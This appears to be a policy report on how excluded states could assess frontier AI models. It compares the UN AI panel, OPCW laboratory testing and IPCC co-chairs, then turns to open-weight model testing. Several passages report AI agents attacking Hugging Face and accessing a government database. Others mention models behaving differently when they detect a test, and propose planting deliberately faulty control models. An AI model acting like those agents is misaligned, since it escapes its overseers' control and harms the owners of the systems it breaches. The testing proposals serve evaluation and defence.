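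More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The 40 selected come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. In March 2026 they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The United States' representative criticized the selection process as "nontransparent", the Inquirer reports, and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

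Under the resolution, the panel is to publish one report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. It may not prescribe policy or deal with military AI. It is to work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which rules out a testing programme. Members can read what AISI, METR or a developer has published, judge how convincing it is, and consult outside experts informally. But they have no right of access to any model under the resolution, and no developer has to answer their questions.

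### What the panel has produced

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the problem of excluded states much as Adan and colleagues do, and concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It suggests national and regional safety institutes, technical secondments for regulators, and coalitions that pool money, data and computing power.

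The panel depends on others for evidence too. Its chart of rising test scores uses data from the research group Epoch AI, and its references on Mythos Preview include Anthropic's own technical report. The panel's report gives a ministry the judgement of a far more diverse group than any developer's staff, but the panel could not rerun Anthropic's tests to check for mistakes.

The first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory. The agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but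 it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the attack mainly as a failure of the model when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They fear this distracts from the company's legal liability. The criticism is a little unfair, since the panel called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson in its press release. But the panel cannot determine how much each factor contributed. A tester with access could put the same model in a well-secured environment and a different model in the poorly secured one, then count how often each broke out. AISI did something similar when it reran its own July incident in simulation.

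The second brief, published on 22 November, covers the skills and resources that countries need to benefit from AI. It advises that building frontier models is not the only route, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* also notes that users can bypass safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data, and that test sets developed with native speakers let countries check how systems perform. This advice is useful to a government buying a chatbot but does not help one learn about an unreleased model.

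### The International AI Safety Report

Another international group, also chaired by Bengio, reviews the evidence for the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. An advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and several international organisations supports the work, and Britain's AISI provides the secretariat.

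The Safety Report focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways of managing those risks. The UN panel has a wider remit that includes jobs, education, human rights and the benefits of AI. Neither involves testing models. The Safety Report has the longer record, but a government that distrusts Britain might prefer a panel appointed by the General Assembly.

The two reports do not count as independent confirmation of each other. They share a chair, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for its statement that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. If both groups rely on the same study by a developer, their agreement adds little evidence for its result. A second reading of the study is still useful when a company has described its own results too favourably.

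### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people attended, including people from governments, technology companies and safety institutes, according to 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He urged states to develop it within a year and to establish credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

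The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also get help to put these into practice. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said before the summit that the framework was "not a treaty" and not regulation. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Gill says countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. Common methods would at least let a small state compare two foreign test results. Guterres did not say who would do the independent evaluation. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

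Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, had more specific demands. She agreed with an interviewer that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. The hacking scenario was plausible. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

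A kill switch would protect Barbados from a model it had bought and come to rely on. It would not stop an agent running on a computer in another country. Liability matters more in that case, but Barbados would need a court that could make a foreign company pay. Developers would also find it harder to refuse a clause shared by many small states' contracts than a demand from Barbados alone.

Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Like a regional institute's own computers, the pools would mainly help test models that anyone can download.

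None of these proposals had firm backing when the summit ended. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and the news reports describe appeals for money rather than commitments.

| Proposal | Position after the summit |
|---|---|
| Risk framework within a year | Guterres asked states to begin discussions; they have not agreed a text |
| Independent oversight | Part of the proposed framework, with no body named to provide it |
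| Kill switch and liability | Mottley's demands; no reported agreement from developers |
| Regional computing pools | Proposed by participants; no reported funding |
| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | Proposed by Guterres; no reported contributions at the summit |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued; it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the Global South |

States have backed two declarations made elsewhere. By the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported France's Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to access markets. That requirement would give the declaration some force, but only in markets as valuable as the EU's.

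### China's proposed organisation and the Fudan argument

China wants a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China offered the city as its headquarters. In June 2026, Wang Yi invited all countries to join. Chinese officials have presented the organization as a way to share the benefits of AI, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards.

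Such a body could train testers and pay for computers, which many poor countries need. It could provide independent findings on Chinese models only if Chinese developers let its staff test them before release and publish the results. American developers would be very unlikely to give unreleased models to an organisation based in Shanghai, and the US government could forbid it.

*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, provides a good test for China's proposal, although it was not written for that purpose. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion depends more on capability than on formal participation, and that it is easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories. They count a country as included when it can evaluate models, regulate what it buys, build datasets and obtain computing power. They recommend multilateral finance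 for building this capacity, and they want regions to recognise one another's testing tools.

By that standard, a state would not be included merely by joining China's organisation or having a national on the UN panel. Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South will act as a single bloc, because its members differ too much in what they can do and whom they depend on. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as the cost of computing power or data in local languages. Shared testing could be another area for such cooperation, since India and Barbados both need it despite having little else in common.

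### What a secretariat that tests models would need

Unlike the panel, a technical secretariat for AI could run its own tests on frontier models. It would give every member the results and leave governments to judge the risk, much as the nuclear test-ban secretariat gives its members monitoring data and leaves them to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The General Assembly could set up the secretariat by resolution, but it could not oblige a private company to hand over a model that way.

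**Access agreements.** The secretariat would need a written agreement with each developer and its home government. The government's signature matters because the staff would come from many countries, and under an order like the June 2026 export ban, only the Americans among them could keep testing an American model. The agreement would have to include everything a written guarantee for Britain would need. American and Chinese developers would also have to accept the same terms, or each country would dismiss the findings about its own models as biased.

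In return, one evaluation that many governments accepted would save developers much of the work of arranging access with each body, and fewer outsiders would handle their models. In 2026 Anthropic dealt separately with Britain, India, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and ENISA over access to its models.

If the secretariat tested 15 models a year and spent 20 working days on each, the period the EU's code of practice suggests, it would need two testing teams, because one team working 220 days a year could complete only 11 evaluations. It would also need people to write new tests, secure the computers and check answers in many languages. It should own or rent the machines that host its simulated targets and store its records.

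If all this cost $20 million a year, twice the budget above for a regional institute, it would be about a seventh of the test-ban organisation's 2025 budget. Under the UN scale of assessments, the United States would pay about $4.4 million and the poorest members about $200 each. The panel's funding would be too insecure for a testing body. Its founding resolution provides secretariat support "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

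The UN's members include states that attack one another's computer networks, so the secretariat could not give all of them the full record of a successful test attack. Every government could receive the scores, the settings, the number of attempts and an account of what went wrong. Only cleared staff would see working attack methods, and they would report any new software flaw to the software's maker first. Small states would have to trust the secretariat about the withheld material. To make that easier, a few vetted experts, drawn by lot from different regions, could read it in a secure room and report whether withholding it was justified.

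Secrecy also depends on whose orders the staff follow. Panel members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Testers would have to make the same promise and accept a duty of confidentiality that continued after they left.

A testing secretariat should be free to publish its findings without approval from its members or from developers. The panel is a useful precedent, because its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. A developer could have ten working days to comment, but the director would decide what to publish. All members should receive the report at the same time. The secretariat should also announce when a developer has refused to let it test a model, so that governments do not assume the model has no problems because there is no report.

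The EU could give such a body some legal authority by appointing the secretariat's staff as outside experts under the AI Act. But confidentiality rules would prevent those staff from sharing what they learned with the rest of the UN, so the body would still need agreements with developers.

### Slow decisions, great-power refusal and borrowed staff

Governments take time to reach decisions together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the UN's climate science panel needs six to seven years for each cycle of reports. Frontier models now appear weeks apart. The AI panel shows that a UN body can work faster when governments do not have to approve its text. It finished its first report about three months after its first meeting and published its brief on the Hugging Face attack two months after the event.

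Creating the panel took much longer. World leaders agreed to establish it in September 2024, but the General Assembly did not appoint its members until February 2026. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations article that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution. Those negotiations concerned a panel that only reads research. Negotiating access to secret models would be harder, and vague terms would be more dangerous because developers would exploit any gaps. Even if the secretariat worked quickly, it would take a long time to set up.

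A more serious difficulty is that the United States does not want UN bodies to take on this role. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Although no country has a veto in the General Assembly, Washington can effectively block assessments by stopping American companies from sharing models. China could also refuse access to its companies' unreleased models. The panel's future is uncertain too, since the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference at a review in 2027.

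Supporters can reply that American policy can change. The White House reversed its request about Britain within weeks, and the United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. The secretariat could also begin with willing developers and with models that anyone may download, to build a record it can show when Washington is more receptive. That would be worth doing, but the objection stands for as long as the United States refuses, because excluded states would still have to take others' word about the models that worry them most.

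The last objection is that staff may have conflicts of interest, because many experienced testers come from the leading laboratories. Four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. The resolution requires them to disclose such interests, but they still have an incentive to judge their employers leniently. A tester who hopes to work for a developer later has a similar incentive but no current interest to disclose.

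The secretariat could bar former AI company employees from testing their old company's models for a year or two, and bar testers from joining a company they had recently evaluated. These rules would shrink an already small pool of recruits, particularly at UN salaries. AISI's experience suggests that hiring from AI companies is still worthwhile, but it would be safer to mix these recruits with testers trained elsewhere and have a second team repeat part of each evaluation.

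The UN's own offices could also be an obstacle. Oweke describes agencies competing for mandates as donors give less, and says governments did not want to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN's digital technology office. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway. The panel's three drafting staff answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only for administration, which protects the panel's text. A testing body could copy this arrangement.

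## Shared and rotating assessment roles in chemical weapons and climate science

Governments can also share technical work without giving it all to a central testing body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, sends samples from its investigations to national laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. Several of these laboratories belong to governments that accuse one another of using chemical weapons, so the OPCW needs results that do not depend on trusting any single laboratory.

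### How a laboratory qualifies

Any laboratory in a member state can apply for designation. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), it needs accreditation under an international quality standard. It must also earn three As, or two As and a B, in three consecutive proficiency tests. The OPCW normally runs two such tests a year for environmental samples, and has a separate programme for biomedical samples such as blood.

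In each test, laboratories receive samples that another laboratory has secretly spiked with chemicals connected with chemical weapons. They have 15 days from opening the samples to report what they found, as a British government scientist explains in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

The 58th test, which ended in March 2026, used seven chemicals. A laboratory that identified all seven with enough supporting data got an A, and one that missed a single chemical got a B. Other laboratories that found more than they missed got a C, and the rest got a D. Hungary's military laboratory named all seven but got a D because its data did not prove any of them (OPCW, 2026).

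The penalty for a false positive is harsher. In the 57th test, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, but the OPCW (2025) gave it an F for reporting one that was not there. This makes sense because a false positive in a real investigation could lead to a false accusation against a state.

These tests are hard even for experienced chemists. Only two of the 17 regular participants got an A in the 57th test, and 12 of 25 did in the 58th. A designated laboratory must demonstrate its competence again every year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status, and in either case stops sending it real samples. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and the steps it has taken in response before entering another test.

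In March 2026 four laboratories were under suspension. The published grades suggest that they were one of India's two laboratories and those of Japan, Poland and Romania, the only four with a C or D in their last three tests.

### Twenty-nine laboratories, none of them in Africa

The March 2026 list has 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including suspended ones. Fourteen are in Europe, including two in Russia, and ten are in Asia, in countries as politically different as Iran and Japan. The United States has two, and Australia, Brazil and Türkiye have one each. In 2021, Brazil's army laboratory became the first in Latin America to join the list.

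Africa had an OPCW-designated laboratory for less than two years. Algeria's National Institute of Criminalistics and Criminology began seeking designation in 2014, according to its staff in an OPCW bulletin (2025). It bought equipment, took the OPCW's easier competency tests and sent staff to train at a Finnish designated laboratory. From 2021 it also worked with a German one under the OPCW's twinning scheme, which pairs candidates with experienced laboratories. The institute won accreditation in 2022 and designation in April 2024, the first for an African laboratory since 2006.

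The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) includes the laboratory among its 30, but the list of March 2026 does not. This is probably because the laboratory received an F in 2025, though the OPCW has not publicly given a reason. The designation had taken ten years of investment, and the laboratory could lose it for wrongly reporting one chemical.

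Other candidates get similar help. The twinning scheme began in 2016 for laboratories in developing and transition economies (OPCW, *Invitation to Submit Expressions of Interest*, 2016) and has since merged with an older assistance programme. In the run-up to May 2023, the OPCW gave African and Latin American candidates seminars, individual evaluation visits and a workshop (OPCW, 2023). Asian candidates can also apply for twinning.

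The results of the 58th test give some idea of how far the candidates still have to go. Laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa got Bs, one in Morocco got a C, and Malaysia's two got a C and a D. In unscored trials, Kenya's Government Chemist proved the presence of three of the seven chemicals, and a second Moroccan laboratory proved the presence of all seven.

### Split samples and hidden controls

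When investigators bring back a sample, the OPCW divides it and sends portions to at least two designated laboratories, which analyse them separately. The laboratories may also receive a control, to which the OPCW has added known chemicals, and a blank, which contains none. If a laboratory misses a chemical in the control or finds one in the blank, its other results may be wrong too.

The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories worked on which case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*, but published proficiency test grades give some indication of which ones it has used. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that handles real samples and the accompanying controls well can get an automatic A in its next proficiency test. Laboratories in China, Finland, France, Iran, the Netherlands and the United States all got one in the 56th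 test. They need not have worked on the same samples, but the OPCW had evidently relied on laboratories from rival states within a fairly short period.

Hidden controls can also cause political trouble. In 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that its staff had put a precursor of BZ in the control sample. The laboratory had done its job correctly, but because the procedure was confidential, Lavrov could present the control as a suppressed finding.

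### Khan Shaykhun, from sample to finding

On 4 April 2017 an attack on Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in northern Syria, killed more than 80 people, many of whom had symptoms of nerve agent poisoning. The OPCW's fact-finding team considered the town too dangerous to visit, so its members went to Turkey, where they attended the autopsies of three victims and collected samples from survivors in hospital.

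Two designated laboratories analysed the samples from the dead, and two others analysed samples from seven survivors. By 19 April all four had found signs of exposure to sarin or a very similar substance. The team also received soil and other material from the town, some through Syrian rescue workers and some from the Syrian government, and both sets contained sarin. In June the team concluded that sarin or a similar substance had poisoned the victims, but its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

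That task fell to a joint UN-OPCW investigation, which the Security Council had created in 2015 with Russia's support. The investigators compared impurities in the Khan Shaykhun samples with the chemistry of a sarin precursor from Syria's declared stockpile, and several matched. On 26 October 2017, they reported that they were confident the Syrian government was responsible, based on these matches, witness accounts, flight information and analysis of the bomb crater.

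Russia rejected the finding, objecting that the investigators had not visited the town and that people outside the OPCW had collected the material from the crater. It also argued that someone could have set off the sarin on the ground. Some of these criticisms had substance. The investigators themselves reported that hospital records showed 57 patients admitted before the attack. They could not tell whether this was the result of staging or bad record-keeping in the chaos, but did not think it changed their conclusion.

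Russia had vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate two days before the report came out. It vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November, and the investigation ended. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Russia disputed the organisation's authority to do so. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a fifth OPCW report identifying perpetrators in Syria, from January 2026.

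Four laboratories tested split samples and all identified sarin, which made it hard to argue that one of them had made a mistake or lied. Russia said little against that finding and mostly disputed how the sarin had reached the town. But laboratory tests can't establish who dropped a bomb or repair a gap in the record of who handled a sample before it arrived. A government determined to reject the conclusion could concentrate on the steps that had not been shared among laboratories.

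AI testing has a similar weak point at the start. If a developer gave four institutes a weaker version of its model than the one it planned to sell, all four could agree on a misleading result.

### Paired chairs in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and runs no experiments of its own. Its authors are unpaid volunteers, divided into three working groups: one on the physical climate, one on the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and one on cutting emissions. Two co-chairs lead each group, by convention one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

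The pairs of co-chairs that governments elected in 2023 come from France and China, the Netherlands and Singapore, and the United States and Malaysia. Co-chairs help select the authors and oversee the drafting for an assessment cycle of several years. Each group always has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, so developing countries do not have to wait their turn, as they would if a single chair rotated. The developing-country category is crude, however, because it includes both Singapore and Malawi.

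Authorship has also become more evenly shared. When the IPCC chose 721 experts in 2018 for its sixth assessment, 44% came from developing countries and economies in transition, up from 37% for the fifth. In 2025 it chose 664 experts from 111 countries for the seventh, and the share rose to 51%. Developing countries and economies in transition have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so their scientists are still under-represented relative to population.

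Nationality is an imperfect guide to whose ideas enter the report. In 2016, Esteve Corbera and colleagues traced the careers of authors who covered emissions cuts in the fifth assessment and found that American and British institutions had trained a disproportionate number of them. Authors can also assess only the research that someone has paid for and published. A Kenyan lead author may have an equal say over a chapter on African agriculture but find that most of the studies come from European universities.

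The co-chairs' support staff are another source of inequality because a rich country usually pays for much of their unit. In February 2025 NASA ended its contract for the unit supporting the IPCC's group on emissions, and the American co-chair, Katherine Calvin, missed the panel's meeting in Hangzhou. The Malaysian co-chair, Joy Jacqueline Pereira, remained in post. Having two co-chairs protected the group's leadership from a change of policy by one government, but it did not protect the support staff.

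### Who chairs, who designs and who runs the test

People use "rotation" for three different arrangements. States can take turns chairing an assessment, designing the test, or running the test. The chair influences the agenda, the timetable and the choice of experts, but a state that only chairs presides over evidence that others produce.

The IPCC shares the role of chair and does not run tests. The OPCW's permanent staff keep overall control of its proficiency tests, but different laboratories volunteer to prepare the samples and evaluate the answers. The first pair in the table comes from the OPCW (2025) report on the 56th test, and the last three pairs come from the OPCW (2025) schedule published in October.

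| Test | Samples prepared by | Answers evaluated by |
|---|---|---|
| 56th | Britain | Brazil |
| 57th | Finland | United States |
| 58th | South Korea | Spain |
| 59th (planned for 2026) | Belgium | China |
| 60th (planned for 2026–27) | Norway | United States |
| 61st (planned for 2027) | No volunteer yet | No volunteer yet |

Preparing a test is a lot of work, and British staff spent months checking the samples for the 56th. In return, a laboratory that prepares or marks a test well gets an A for it. Participants can challenge the marking when they discuss the draft results at a meeting, and they then have two weeks to comment.

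The empty row shows that rotation depends on laboratories volunteering. Only designated laboratories can volunteer, so a candidate cannot help design the tests until it has passed them. The African laboratories all take the tests without helping to design them.

Britain and Singapore led every exercise in the AI joint tests, and the leaders always ran the models as well. Appointing a Kenyan official as chair would not have changed who led the exercises or who ran the models.

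### A schedule for four AI institutes

Suppose the institutes of Britain, Singapore, South Korea and Kenya agree to test four frontier models over a year or so, one in each round. The institute leading a round writes the new tasks and scoring rules and runs the test. Two others repeat the test on the same model with their own computers and staff. The fourth only reviews the records.

| Round | Leads | Replicate | Reviews |
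|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | South Korea, Kenya | Singapore |
| 2 | Singapore | Britain, Kenya | South Korea |
| 3 | South Korea | Britain, Singapore | Kenya |
| 4 | Kenya | Singapore, South Korea | Britain |

Over the four rounds, each institute leads once, reviews once and replicates twice. No two institutes review each other, which makes it harder to exchange lenient reviews. Each reviewer leads the next round, so it already knows in detail what went wrong in the last one. Kenya leads last, after replicating two tests and reviewing a third.

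The leader would have to finish writing the test before the model arrived. If the developer then allowed 20 working days, the institutes could spend the first three confirming that they had the same version and settings, the next nine running the test, and another four comparing records. They would have four days left for the review and the report.

If the test consists of 20 exercises with ten attempts at each, each institute makes 200 attempts. If the model succeeds about half the time, chance alone could produce a gap of up to roughly 10 percentage points between two institutes. A result of 55% in London and 49% in Nairobi would need no explanation. If the results were 55% and 35%, the institutes would have to compare their software, instructions and time limits before anyone published a score. A similar check in the first joint exercise traced Singapore's low mathematics score to a technical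 fault.

The reviewer could re-mark 60 of the 600 records, chosen at random with the institutes' names removed, plus any that the others disputed. If exercises cost as much as those in the budget for a regional institute, each institute would spend up to $200,000 on queries, so replication would add up to $400,000 per model, before salaries.

To adapt the OPCW's controls to AI, a small permanent staff could take an older model, train it to misbehave in particular circumstances, and give it to the institutes under a code name alongside an unaltered copy. An institute that missed the planted fault would have to treat its own reports of "no problem found" with caution, and one that reported a fault in the unaltered copy would have to check its scoring. The staff should publish details of the controls with the results, so that nobody could later present a planted fault as a hidden finding about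 the real model.

Two co-chairs, one from a country with an experienced institute and one from an excluded state, could serve for all four rounds. They would choose the models and risks to examine and settle disputes about publication. Neither should work for any of the four institutes, so that chairing stays separate from the institutes' work.

### Lost continuity, uneven skill and the gain in independence

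If every leader wrote a new test, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores between the first and fourth models came from how dangerous the models were or how hard the tests were. The permanent staff could keep ten of the 20 exercises unchanged all year and let each leader replace the other ten. Comparisons over time would then rest on 100 attempts per institute, and chance could account for a difference of about 14 points between two models. The fixed exercises would also have to stay secret from developers.

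Uneven skill is a harder problem, because a weak leader could write tasks that miss a dangerous ability, and the two replicating institutes would then miss it too. The OPCW excludes laboratories that fail its exam. If AI institutes adopted a single exam of that kind, they would probably end up with a list much like the OPCW's, with no African members, and the excluded states would be no better off. Without an exam, a developer could fairly dismiss the results whenever an inexperienced institute led.

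It would be better to qualify institutes separately for each kind of test, as the OPCW does for environmental and biomedical samples. Kenya's team has already written fraud tasks and checked automated scoring in Kiswahili, so it could qualify to lead fraud tests well before it was ready to lead cyberattack tests. Institutes that are still learning could run the tests without being scored. Algeria's experience suggests that qualifying might take years and that institutes should keep receiving help afterward.

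Replication catches a fault in one institute's software, or a score that its government has pressured it to soften, but it does little about a badly chosen task. Each replicating institute should therefore keep some of its attempts, perhaps a quarter, for its own methods. Changing the leader also helps, because South Korea may think to look in the third round for a dangerous ability that Britain overlooked in the first. For that reason, if the institutes could agree to rotate only one role, it should be the design of the test.

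The institutes would still depend on the developer for access. China might also see institutes from Britain, South Korea and Singapore as too close to the United States, however carefully they checked one another's work. The OPCW's results are credible partly because its pool of laboratories includes Chinese, Russian and Iranian ones. An AI testing rotation with a similar range of countries would need American and Chinese developers to give an institute from the other country access to their unreleased models, which neither government is likely to allow soon.

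## Testing models whose weights are public

Any government can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. It can download the weights, run the model on its own or rented computers, and repeat a test as often as it likes. States cannot test a closed model if the developer refuses access, however well they organise a rotation of testers.

### How to test a downloaded model

The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did this in the summer of 2026 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and loaded them onto CAISI's own cloud servers. They repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, on science and mathematics, to check that they had set the model up correctly. They used Inspect, AISI's software platform, for tests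 in which the model worked as an agent. CAISI did not use Z.ai's online service, so the company could not see the questions.

An institute in an excluded state could follow the same steps. Z.ai advertises the model's licence as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The institute could confirm that it and CAISI had tested exactly the same model by comparing digital fingerprints of their files.

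Having the weights also gives testers full access to the model's internals. They can search for a pattern of activity that appears when the model detects signs of a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. They can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, in order to measure what it is able to do. CAISI did not do this retraining, and it warns that its results understate how easily someone with the weights could misuse the model.

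### Hardware and cost

Memory is the main hardware requirement, because all the weights normally have to fit on the chips at once. GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, share a base model, according to SemiAnalysis. If that model has about 700 billion parameters (individual weights) and each takes up one byte, as in the version CAISI ran, the weights need about 700 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has enough room, with some left over for the text the model is working on.

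Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in November 2026, is much larger. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives its size as 3 trillion parameters. Running it at the same precision would take about four such servers. The table uses the rental price assumed for a regional institute, $3 per chip per hour.

| Model | H200 chips | Cost per hour | Four weeks, day and night |
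|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 8 | $24 | about $16,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 32 | $96 | about $65,000 |

Four weeks is a reasonable allowance for testing a model. On a server processing 1,000 tokens a second, ten attempts at AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, would take up to 12 days. A year's salaries for five testers, at the $100,000 each assumed for a regional institute, would cost nearly eight times as much as the chips for four weeks of testing Kimi K3.1 Pro.

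An institute that does not want to manage servers can pay a company to host the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes. However, the host can see the tests and may run the model with different settings.

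### Advice for states with few chips

Even these sums are too high for many African researchers. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi in which only 1% had specialised AI chips on their premises. Another 4% paid for cloud access, mostly spending no more than $1,000 a month, and the rest used ordinary laptops or free online tools. At $3 per chip per hour, $1,000 a month would run an eight-chip server for less than an hour and a half a day. The essay also puts the price of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, at 75% of Kenya's GDP per head. That must be an underestimate, since the chip has sold for several times Kenya's GDP per head.

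A government can afford more computing power than an individual researcher, but it may still have to rent chips abroad. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. If a foreign cloud company cut off a tester, the tester could at least move the model's weights to another provider.

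The Brookings essay's main objection is that open access leaves African researchers dependent on the companies that grant it. Developers decide what to share, and the essay cites OpenAI and France's Mistral as companies that became less open. The objection is weaker for weights that a researcher has already downloaded, because developers can't take them back, but it still applies to the next model. The essay recommends that African researchers pool their computers and specialise in tests that others neglect, such as those in African languages, so that developers have a reason to invite them. It also suggests that governments negotiate for model access in agreements with the leading AI countries, because open access alone will not give them a meaningful role in AI safety.

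The UN's scientific panel, which reviews research but does not test models, gave more optimistic advice on 22 November 2026. Xinhua reports that the panel encouraged countries to adapt open-weight models to local needs, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It said data is the most reusable of countries' investments but the one they spend least on. The panel was mainly advising countries on how to benefit from AI, but a country that followed the advice would have data in its own languages and engineers who could run a large model. It would still need people who know how to test for dangerous abilities.

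### How far open models trail closed ones

The best models are closed, so a state that can test only open-weight models learns about the frontier after a delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that delay with a general index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, with 368 points.

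These figures grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. The figures also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The delay is longer for cybersecurity skills, the ability that has worried governments most in 2026. In October the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

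A model can be close to the frontier in general but well behind it on cyberattacks. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of building attacks on web browser software, the best models ran code of their choosing in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

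Public test scores can make open models look closer to the leading models than they are, perhaps because developers tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

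### Using a new open model to check an old claim

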